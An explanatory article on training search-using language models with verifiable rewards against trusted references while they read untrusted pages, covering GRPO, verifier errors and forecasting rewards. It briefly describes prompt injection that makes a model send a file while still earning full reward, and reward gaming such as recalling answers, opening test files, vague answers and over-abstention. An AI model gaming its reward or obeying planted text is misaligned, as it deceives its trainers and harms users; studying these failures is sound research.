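# Training language models against trusted references while they read untrusted text

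## What the model reads and what grades it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a large amount of existing text. Developers now connect these models to search engines and other tools, so much of what a model reads comes from strangers, including web pages, forum posts, files, and the output of other programs. Some of that text is mistaken, and some is written by people who want the model to go wrong. One response is to train the model on this kind of material, including false pages, and grade its answers against something the trainers have good reason to trust. If the model loses points for believing a false page and gains them for answering correctly despite it, it should learn to rely on the right inputs. This hope rests on several assumptions, which are easier to see in a single task.

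### A supplier, some records and a false review

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions by running many searches, includes a question about which supplier meets two conditions. The right answer is Brindle Components. No single record in the searchable collection states this, but a reader can work it out by combining records, which support it by two separate routes. *DRNOISE* also adds to the collection a short review, written like one from a trade publication, that names Orison Fabrication instead. The records that refute the review remain in the collection, so a model that keeps searching can still find the right answer.

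*DRNOISE* only tests models. Training on this case requires a loop like the one Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built in *Search-R1* to teach language models to use a search engine. With the supplier question, the loop would run as follows.

1. The model receives the question, with instructions to reason first, to search whenever it lacks some piece of knowledge, and to put its final answer between two markers.
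2. The model writes. When it completes a search query, the surrounding program halts it, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top results into the text.
3. The model carries on from there, with the results now part of what it has read. It may search again.
4. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or has used up its allowance of actions.
5. A short program picks out the answer and compares it with the stored one. An exact match earns 1, anything else 0.

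The model never sees the stored answer. It sees pages, and no page carries a label that tells true from false.

The stored answer, "Brindle Components", is the *trusted reference*. In other tasks the reference may be a test, an outcome or a judgement, but the trainers must always obtain it independently of what the model reads during the task. *Untrusted input* is text the model reads while working whose author the trainers neither control nor vouch for. Both the false review and the truthful records are untrusted input, because the term describes how little the trainers know about a page, whatever its quality. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, sorts sources by quality. It classes encyclopedias and respected news organisations as trustworthy, forums and blogs as potentially trustworthy, and fiction and unattributed text as untrustworthy. An encyclopedia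 article that turns up in a search is still untrusted input, because the trainers have not vouched for it.

The *policy* is the model under training, treated as a rule for choosing the next token. It chooses with some randomness, so one question can produce quite different attempts. A complete attempt is a *rollout*. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) use that word for the whole sequence, including retrieved passages, up to the answer or the end of the budget. A program called the *verifier* (or a *judge*, if it is a language model) compares the answer with the reference and outputs a number, the *reward*.

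The exact-match verifier gives 0 to "Orison Fabrication", to an honest admission that the evidence did not settle the matter, and to the partial answer "Brindle". Jayadas and colleagues also use token-F1, which gives partial credit. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that are in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that are in the answer. For "Brindle" these fractions are 1 and 1/2, so the reward is 0.67. "Orison Fabrication" still scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

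### From a grade to a changed model

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for this kind of training. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trainers fit a second model to people's preferences and use it to score answers. RLVR replaces that second model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none for any other. Training raises the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. (Papers in this field call the frozen copy of the starting model the "reference model", which is unrelated to the trusted reference.) *Tulu 3* applied RLVR to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check compliance. Later work applied it to search.

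A reward of 1 means little on its own, since the question may have been easy. The training algorithm has to know what reward to expect, and an older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of roughly the policy's own size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, which gets the expectation by asking the policy the same question many times:

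1. The policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for one question.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse than its group the rollout did:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token the model wrote in rollout $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits how much the algorithm can gain by moving any probability far in one update.

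Suppose the policy attempts the supplier question eight times. Two rollouts work through the records and answer "Brindle Components". Five stop at the review and answer "Orison Fabrication", and one runs out of budget. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each of the other six gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do. Other splits of the group give other values:

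| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 |

The last column turns out to matter more than its place in the formula suggests. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, and leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, the whole update for one question is

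$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of correct rollouts, $\bar{s}_+$ is the average change to the model's parameters that would make the correct rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The difference in brackets gives the direction, towards what the correct rollouts did and away from what the others did. The factor in front is the standard deviation. It is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when all the rollouts agree.

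As a result, the false pages that mislead the model most often are, at first, among those it learns least from. If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group have the same outcome with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. When only one rollout in twenty succeeds on a false page, about two in three groups of eight contain no correct rollout, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

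Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the supplier group would yield advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose samples all receive the same reward and draws extra samples to replace them.

The division also removes the scale of the reward. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and under GRPO that would produce the same advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 as a reward of 1. The size of a penalty can stop mattering in the same way. In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) consider a group in which some rollouts decline to answer, for a reward of 0, and the rest answer wrongly, for a reward of $-\lambda$. They prove that the advantages are the same for every positive $\lambda$.

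The review is not an input to this calculation. If a rollout opens with an excellent query but the model is then misled by the review, the query gets −0.58 too. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that a grade on the final answer provides no supervision for the individual retrieval steps. The model can therefore learn how to treat the review only from averages over many questions. Its habit of trusting unsupported summaries loses probability on balance if it is more common in losing rollouts than in winning ones, but stays if it is equally common in both.

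### Four faults that are easy to confuse

Writers on machine learning use "noise" for several things that can go wrong in such a task. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026), for example, applies the word both to retrieved content that uses up tokens, time or attention without helping and to content that misleads the model. These need to be separated for training because they affect the grade differently.

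*Irrelevant input* contains no error that bears on the question. *NOVA* (2026), a method for training models to state their confidence when they answer from retrieved passages, distinguishes passages on a different topic from passages that share names or themes with the question but lack the information to answer it. A history of Brindle Components that doesn't mention the two conditions would be the second kind. The model should ignore it, and failing to do so mainly wastes budget.

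*False input* is on topic but wrong. *NOVA* calls such passages counterfactual, meaning they contain specific information that supports an incorrect answer. The Orison review is an example. To reject it, the model first has to notice that the records contradict it. The reward is the same whether the reviewer lied or made an honest mistake.

*Input that gives orders* is text addressed to the model and meant to redirect it. Planting such text is known as prompt injection. Checking facts will not expose it, because it can appear on a page whose factual claims are all true. Grading the final answer may also miss it. A model that followed a planted instruction to send a file somewhere, then gave the correct answer, "Brindle Components", would still earn its full point.

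The remaining fault, a *wrong reference*, is an error in the stored answer, which the model doesn't read. Suppose the trainers had stored "Orison Fabrication" by mistake. In the group of eight above, the five rollouts in which the model relied on the review would count as correct, with advantages of about +0.77 each. The two in which it worked through the records would get −1.29 each, the same as the one with no answer. More careful reading cannot fix this, because the update would penalize it.

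### The argument in six premises

The argument for this kind of training is that a model trained against a trusted reference while it reads untrusted text will learn which inputs to rely on, and will keep applying what it learned after training ends. This argument depends on at least the following premises.

1. **The reference is right often enough.** If it is not, the updates favour agreement with the trainers' errors, as in the reversed supplier group.

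2. **The model reads untrusted text but does not learn to imitate it.** If training also makes the retrieved tokens themselves more likely (a loss mask exists to prevent this), the model learns to write the false review however well the verifier grades its answers.

3. **Untrusted text cannot change the grade.** If a page can sway the judge, the reward tracks what the page's author wanted, and the reference no longer anchors anything.

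4. **The model can match the reference only by doing the task.** If it can recall the answer from earlier training, a possibility that Zhao and colleagues raise for search agents, or can find the answer in a file within its reach, it earns the reward without having weighed a single page.

5. **The training cases include ones in which trusting a bad input lowers the reward.** If there are none, credulous and careful rollouts score alike and the advantage cannot separate them. Yang and colleagues make this complaint about ordinary question sets, in which a model never has to tell a claim that many pages repeat from a claim that has evidence behind it.

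6. **What the model learns carries over to inputs unlike those in training.** If it does not, the model has learned the habits of one training set, and an attacker need only do something new.

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a training set for which the last premise may not hold, even though the references are good. The task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open, and the sources carry trust ratings. Every training claim with a low-trust source has "refutes" as its correct answer, while the supported and undecided claims have only high-trust sources. A model could therefore score well on the low-trust claims by answering "refutes" whenever it sees a low rating, without reading the evidence, but it would give the wrong answer when a low-rated source was right.

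Premise 5 also requires more than it appears to. Under GRPO, a bad input must make some rollouts in a group lose reward but not others, because a group in which every rollout fails produces no update. A training set can therefore contain many false pages but few that the model can learn from at its current skill level.

The failures do different kinds of damage. A wrong reference or a corruptible judge pushes the model in a harmful direction. If the model remembers the answers, or if the training cases never penalize credulity, it stays about as gullible as before, though its training score may look excellent. Imitating untrusted text can do harm even when every grade is correct. If what the model learns doesn't carry over to new kinds of input, the training reward won't show it, so trainers can find this failure only by testing the model on kinds of input they kept out of training.

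## What can serve as a trusted reference

The people who built the supplier question knew that the answer was Brindle Components before they added the false review, so the review could not have misled them. Trainers who took their answer from the first trade publication in a search might have stored "Orison Fabrication" as the reference instead. Whether a reference can be trusted depends mostly on how the trainers got it, and five tests cover most of what can go wrong.

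A trusted reference must meet five requirements, and each kind of reference is weak on at least one. It must be *accurate*, and it must be *fresh*, meaning accurate for the date the question asks about. It must be *independent*, so that nobody who wrote the model's inputs could have influenced it. It must be *secret*, meaning that the model can obtain it only by doing the task. It also needs *coverage*, meaning that references of its kind exist for the questions where misplaced trust does harm.

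| Reference | Accuracy | Independence | Secrecy | Coverage | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answer to a factual question | High if someone really checks | Depends on where the checker looked | Weak for well-known facts | Short, settled answers | Decays |
| Executed unit test | Exact for the cases it runs | High | Weak if the model can open the test file | Mostly code | Good until the surrounding software changes |
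| Planted falsehood | High if the original was true | High | Good for invented facts | Only lies that someone thought of | Good in a frozen collection |
| Resolved event | High if the question is precise | High, since the inputs came first | Good if the event postdates the model | Whatever events settle | Good, since it carries a date |
| Expert judgement or rubric | Varies with the expert | Low if the judge relies on the model's own sources | Usually good | Widest | Changes with expert opinion |
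| Curated documents | No better than the curation | Low if they come from the open web | Usually good | Wide | Needs updating |

### Answers that trainers check, run or plant

Checked answers are easy to use but cover a narrow range of questions. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) observe in *Chaining the Evidence* that trainers of search agents mostly rely on synthetic questions with short answers, because a program can verify those automatically. This excludes questions that need a paragraph-long answer. An agent can also reach the right short answer after checking only some of the question's conditions, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent checked them all.

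A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the one it should give. A misleading tutorial can cause the model to write bad code, but it can't make that code pass the test. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Amazon through a series of reinforcement learning stages, starting with the rewards that were hardest for the model to game. Mathematics and coding came first, search came second to last, and a judge's preferences between open-ended answers came last. Training on instruction-following used a rubric judge but still ran early, because the model already followed instructions fairly well and had little room to game the judge. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recipe's conclusions rest on training experience rather than controlled comparisons.

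Trainers can also be sure of the answer by planting the falsehood themselves. They start from a true record and write a false version, so they know which is which without checking any facts. This approach assumes that the original records are true. It also covers only the lies the trainers thought of, and a model may learn to recognize those lies by their writing style.

Expert judgement can cover questions that none of these can, but it is expensive. A cheaper substitute is to have a language model judge answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria a good answer should meet. Zhang and colleagues have a model break each question into single factual statements. The judge then checks whether the agent identified the people or things involved, whether the web pages it cited support each statement, and whether the supported statements connect to the final answer.

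Since the agent chooses those pages, this part of the grade is not independent of the inputs. An agent that cited the Orison review could satisfy a rubric with it. Zhang and colleagues contain the problem by combining the rubric score with a checked answer:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{answer}}\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

Here $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of satisfied statements divided by the best share in the group. A wrong answer gets 0 however well the agent documents it, while a right answer gets between 0.7 and 1. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 48.9 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, compared with 40.5 when only the answer was graded. A 30-billion-parameter model gained less, from 51.1 to 53.7.

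### Events that happened after the inputs were written

Inputs and reference can come from the same newspapers and still be independent, provided the inputs were published before the event that the reference reports. A June article may predict July's events wrongly, but it can't have copied their outcome. Trainers use this by asking the model to forecast. They take a question that events have since settled, pick an earlier date, and let the model read only what had been published by then. The event should also postdate the model's original training data, or the model may have already learned the outcome from that data.

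Keeping to the cut-off takes some care. For *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and showed the model headlines from before that date. Every forecast in their test set is dated after the last training question resolved. They also had another model check the test headlines for information from the future, and excluded the questions where it found any. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live events instead, so the outcome does not yet exist when the model makes its forecast.

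An outcome is either yes or no, while a sensible forecast is usually somewhere in between. The *Brier score* handles this by taking the squared difference between the reported probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The reward is the negative of that penalty:

$$R = -(p-y)^2$$

Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance. The model's average penalty for reporting $p$ is then

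$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2 = (p-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. The same algebra works for any true probability, and a score with this property is called *proper*. Plain distance, $|p-y|$, lacks it:

| Reported probability | Squared penalty if it happens | Squared penalty if it doesn't | Average squared penalty | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
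| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Plain distance rewards the model for claiming certainty, whereas the squared penalty rewards it for reporting the probability the evidence supports. The squared penalty therefore tests whether the model can judge how much weight to give a source as well as whether to believe it. If the event doesn't happen, a model that takes a speculative article at face value and reports 0.95 gets a penalty of about 0.90, while one that discounts the article and reports 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.36.

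This works only on average. When an event has a 70% chance of happening, an overconfident report of 0.9 scores better than the honest 0.7 seven times out of ten. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, so the training set needs many events.

GRPO can also undo the incentive. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and the rollouts in a group report values close to 0.7. A slightly higher report gains 0.6 per unit of probability if the event happens and loses 1.4 if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the gain and loss are both 0.42, so the reports stay where they are. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the gain and loss equal before weighting. The gain is more likely, by 0.7 to 0.3, so the reports drift towards certainty.

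When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO with no other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although some outputs now contained gibberish or switched between languages. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes, where the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes. In its experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened their Brier scores but left the share of correct top choices about the same, so trainers who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

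Forecast training produces real but moderate gains. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on data that included about 100,000 generated questions. The model scored 0.215 on 1,265 test questions before training and 0.190 afterward, with seven forecasts combined for each question. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and market prices scored 0.151. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary method produced the generated questions.

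Prediction markets offer few questions, and most are yes-or-no, so a model can be right by chance half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) uses one language model to write questions from about 248,000 news articles and a second to filter them, partly to remove leaked answers. The filtering kept 52,183 of about 745,000 candidates. The forecasting model is given up to five passages from articles published at least a month before the question was due to resolve, then gives a short answer and its probability $q$. A right answer scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one scores $-q^2$.

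That score is proper, but it barely rewards guessing on hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported with 10% confidence, scores 0.01 on average, while a non-answer with zero confidence scores 0. The model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a correct answer, so the same guess scores 0.11 on average, and the best $q$ to report stays the same. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose. Their 8-billion-parameter model then had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions from news outlets that were not in the training set.

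In both of these experiments the researchers chose what the model read, but Ye and colleagues let their model search a dated news archive. They trained it on 1,028 events, with forecasts at several dates for each. On events from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every outcome equal probability. These scores sum the squared error over every possible outcome, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. The crowd's forecasts still had a better logarithmic score than the trained model's.

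Ye and colleagues also tested finding evidence separately from using it. They froze the articles the model had found before and after training and gave each set to several readers. The articles found after training improved every reader's score, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. But it also led by 0.035 when neither had any articles, so better use of evidence accounts for only part of the 0.06 lead. The archives held ordinary news rather than planted lies, so these experiments mainly measure how well a model handles incomplete or mistaken reporting.

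### Documents that an answer must not contradict

Most questions people ask have neither a resolution date nor a one-word answer. For these, trainers can collect documents and penalize any answer that conflicts with them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) calls its version of this method a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

1. Before training, a program searches Google, using the response already stored with each prompt as the query. It keeps up to ten web pages and drops any prompt with fewer than three.
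2. The policy writes a response. A keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from that prompt's pages.
3. A verifier, the language model Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the entire response and the passages, and looks for a clear contradiction such as a wrong date or name.
4. The reward is 0 if it finds one and 1 if it doesn't. Leaving something out costs nothing, and neither does adding something that the passages don't mention.

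Chen and colleagues compared this with VeriScore, which splits a response into separate claims and rewards the share that the pages support. For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score, for general helpfulness | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

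The model trained on VeriScore raised its share of supported claims by being vaguer or by adding true but irrelevant facts. With the binary reward, a response with one wrong date loses the whole point, however many true facts it adds. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

The training also made the model abstain much more often. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall. "I don't know" receives the same reward as a right answer, so only the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the model answering. When Chen and colleagues set that penalty too low, the model learned to write short, uninformative responses. They also stopped training if a checkpoint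 lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, which may have helped to preserve the model's other skills.

This reference does poorly on independence. The documents are whatever Google returned, and nobody vouched for the individual pages, though Chen and colleagues describe them as reliable. The stored responses used as search queries came from conversations with OpenAI's models, so an error in one could steer the search towards pages that repeat it. A false claim also passes if the eight passages don't mention its subject. If the Orison review were the only relevant passage, the verifier would give 0 to "Brindle Components" and 1 to "Orison Fabrication".

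The policy in these experiments answered from memory, and only the verifier saw the pages. The results therefore show that checking for contradictions can reduce false statements, but not whether a model that reads false pages would learn to discount them.

### Shared, outdated and disputed answers

Wikipedia can be both an input and a reference. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, an opinion piece, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) list it among the online sources that people with an agenda can distort. They also recommend considering FEVER, a benchmark that labels claims as supported or refuted according to evidence from Wikipedia. If the model and the verifier both read the live article, a vandal's edit changes both the input and the grade, and the verifier rewards the model for copying the edit. Trainers can prevent this by giving the verifier a checked,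 frozen copy, and the vandalized live page then becomes a useful training case. Errors that were already in the article when the trainers froze it, and that their check missed, remain in both versions.

The correct answer to a question can also change over time. "Who is the prime minister of Ukraine?" had one correct answer before parliament voted on 17 July 2025 and another afterwards. If the trainers stored the old name, a model that found a newer article would score lower than one that relied on an outdated page, so training would teach models to prefer outdated sources. Chandak and colleagues avoid this by asking who will be confirmed "by 17 July 2025" and by naming the official announcement that determines the answer. The date can still be wrong, because newspapers sometimes report events late. For their test questions, they had a model with web search look for the earliest date on which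 the answer was available, but they did not run this check on the training set.

Careful sources disagree on some questions, such as the long-run effects of a policy or how to describe a territorial conflict. The instructions to Chen and colleagues' binary verifier contain no rule for conflicting passages. A verifier that followed them literally would give 0 to a response that made either side's claim, since each claim contradicts some passage, and 1 to a response that avoided the subject. The VeriScore instructions, by contrast, count a claim as inconclusive if some passages support it and others contradict it. Trainers who want a definite answer can remove one side's documents, but the reward will then train the model toward the opinion of whoever removed them, and the training score won't show this.

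Part of such a dispute can sometimes be turned into a forecast. If economists disagree about a tax, their predictions about employment can be checked against next year's figures, though those figures can't settle whether the tax is fair. Trainers can also use a description of the disagreement as the reference and grade the model on how accurately it reports the dispute. Someone must still decide which disagreements deserve this treatment. Ferentinos and colleagues describe an industry that profits from undermining trust in medicine, and a rule that treated every published objection as a real controversy would reward that industry's work. They regard managing these risks as a problem of trust and governance rather than a technical task, which seems right for contested questions. Trainers can't use a formula to choose the reference, but they can record who chose it and why.

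### Whether the problem has only moved

A sceptic might further object that the method depends on trainers who can tell good references from bad ones, even though models need the training because nobody can reliably tell good web pages from bad ones. The sceptic might say that trainers with this skill should apply it to the pages, and that trainers without it are calling references "trusted" only because they have stopped checking them.

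Checking a reference is a much smaller job than checking everything the model reads. Chandak and colleagues' forecaster draws on a pool of a million articles, and an attacker could add more to the open web every day. People went through the 302 questions in their test set by hand. Ye and colleagues needed only 1,028 outcomes to grade 3,965 forecasting tasks. Trainers check a reference once, before training, and they can choose questions that are easy to check. They don't need to know which of the pages the model will read are false, because they can tell from the outcomes which forecasts went wrong.

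This answers the sceptic when someone can verify the answers and the set is small enough to check in full. It is a weaker answer for large training sets, which are usually checked by another language model. Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check their 52,183 training questions instead of doing it by hand. They gave the model each question with its source article, and it reproduced the stored answer 95% of the time. Some of the remaining 5% may be the model's mistakes, and the rest are wrong or ambiguous references that stayed in the training set.

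## How errors in the reference affect learning

Some training sets contain far more wrong references than Chandak and colleagues' forecasting questions. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked 600 items from a widely used set of database questions and corrected 372. Premise 1 requires references to be right often enough, and researchers disagree about how often is enough. Some report that a model learns nearly as much from wrong answers as from right ones, while others find that every added error lowers accuracy. Their experiments mostly use mathematics and code, where the model reads no untrusted pages, so they show the effect of wrong references alone.

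### Wrong answers and faulty verifiers

A correct answer can be marked wrong because the stored answer is wrong, or because the verifier does not match two equivalent answers. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives an example of the second error, in which a verifier that compares answers character by character rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ when the stored answer is $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, although the two are equal.

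Rejecting a right answer is a *false negative*, and accepting a wrong one is a *false positive*. Rule-based verifiers are prone to false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of a mathematics training set in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected were right. Language models acting as judges are more prone to false positives, and a writer can provoke some of these on purpose. A wrong reference causes both errors. If the right answer is "Brindle Components" but the trainers store "Orison Fabrication", every "Brindle Components" is a false negative and every "Orison Fabrication" is a false positive.

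The effect of an error also depends on whether it repeats. If a judge misgrades one attempt in ten at random, its mistakes fall on different attempts each time the question comes up, so they can average out. A wrong stored answer causes the same mistake every time, as does a rule-based verifier that can't parse a certain format. Much of the theory assumes that errors are redrawn at random each time, which makes them easier to analyse.

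### When the errors are redrawn each time

Plesner and colleagues study a simple error that is redrawn each time a question comes up. With probability $p$, the verifier inverts its verdicts on the entire group of rollouts, so every reward $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$.

1. The group's mean $m$ becomes $1-m$. A rollout's distance from the mean was $r_i-m$ and is now $(1-r_i)-(1-m) = -(r_i-m)$.
2. The standard deviation depends only on the size of these distances, so it doesn't change. Every advantage $A_i$ therefore becomes $-A_i$.
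3. The model gets $A_i$ with probability $1-p$ and $-A_i$ with probability $p$, so the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i'] = (1-p)A_i - pA_i = (1-2p)A_i$$

In the supplier group, the two correct rollouts had advantages of +1.73 and the other six had −0.58. With $p = 0.3$, the expected values are 0.4 times as large, or +0.69 and −0.23, so the average update is still in the right direction. But individual updates vary widely. A correct rollout gets +1.73 70% of the time and −1.73 the other 30%, a standard deviation of about 1.59. The model must therefore train on the question, or on others that teach the same habit, many times before the average effect emerges from the noise.

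The models in Plesner and colleagues' experiments had that chance. They trained on 374 short Python exercises and met each one about 33 times in 260 training steps. The score was the share of unit tests passed on 90 other exercises, checked by running the tests without any inversions. For Qwen3 8B, the clean score averaged 0.890 over two late checkpoints. Inverting up to 20% of groups cost less than 1 point, and inverting 30% cost 2.0. The best scores reached during training show a similar pattern:

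| Groups inverted | Expected advantage, relative to clean | Change in best score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.63 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.42 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.05 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.34 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0 | −30.14 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

The intervals are based on three to six training runs per setting and don't include the uncertainty from using only 90 exercises. Even at a 50% inversion rate, the best score was 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training. The inversions did not affect a fixed penalty for leaving out the code block, so the model could still learn the format.

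Inverting a whole group's rewards is also a mild error, because it keeps the right and wrong rollouts apart, whereas inverting one rollout's reward mixes them. If one of the "Orison" rollouts in the supplier group passes by mistake, the group appears to have three successes. The advantages of the two correct rollouts fall from +1.73 to +1.29, and that of the misled one rises from −0.58 to +1.29. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 with whole groups inverted, 0.864 with single rollouts inverted and 0.854 with single test results inverted. The lower two figures come from only two runs each.

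Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of true passes, but a larger share of the smaller judge's predicted passes were wrong. These false positives may therefore explain the gap, though one run per judge isn't enough to establish that.

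### The threshold in *Rate or Fate?*

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors merely slow learning (its rate) or change where it ends up (its fate). Let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. A correct answer earns a reward of $1-b$ on average, and a wrong answer earns $a$. The difference,

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

is known in statistics as Youden's index. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, which can't change its sign. If $w$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in a simplified model of training with very small steps

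$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the learning speed. When $J$ is positive, $w$ shrinks towards zero. When $J$ is zero, nothing systematic happens, and when it is negative, the wrong answers take over. The starting model must sometimes be right, since $w = 1$ also gives no movement.

Overall accuracy doesn't determine whether a verifier meets the threshold. Suppose the model gets a question right one time in twenty. A verifier that rejects every answer is 95% accurate, but its $J$ is 0, so the model learns nothing from it. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones is only 43% accurate, but its $J$ is 0.35, so the model should improve.

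According to this theory, any positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy. Rad and colleagues estimate that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach it, but their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, the remaining error eventually falls as $1/t^2$, but with any false negatives it falls only as $1/t$. Cutting a small error rate to a hundredth of its value then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10. With a fixed training budget, this slowdown would appear as a lower final score, much like the 8-point loss at 40% inversion, where $J$ is 0.2.

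In an experiment on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainers know $a$ and $b$, they can undo the errors on average. Let $r$ be the reward a perfect verifier would give and $\tilde r$ the one the model receives. The average of $\tilde r$ is $1-b$ when $r = 1$ and $a$ when $r = 0$, so both cases fit on one line:

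$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r$$

Solving for $r$ gives what Cai and colleagues call the *backward correction*:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

The corrected reward is an *unbiased* estimate of $r$, meaning that its average equals $r$. This requires $a+b$ to be less than 1, the same condition as a positive $J$. When $a+b$ is close to 1, the corrected rewards become large and erratic. For example, if both rates are 0.45, an accepted answer gets 5.5 and a rejected one gets −4.5.

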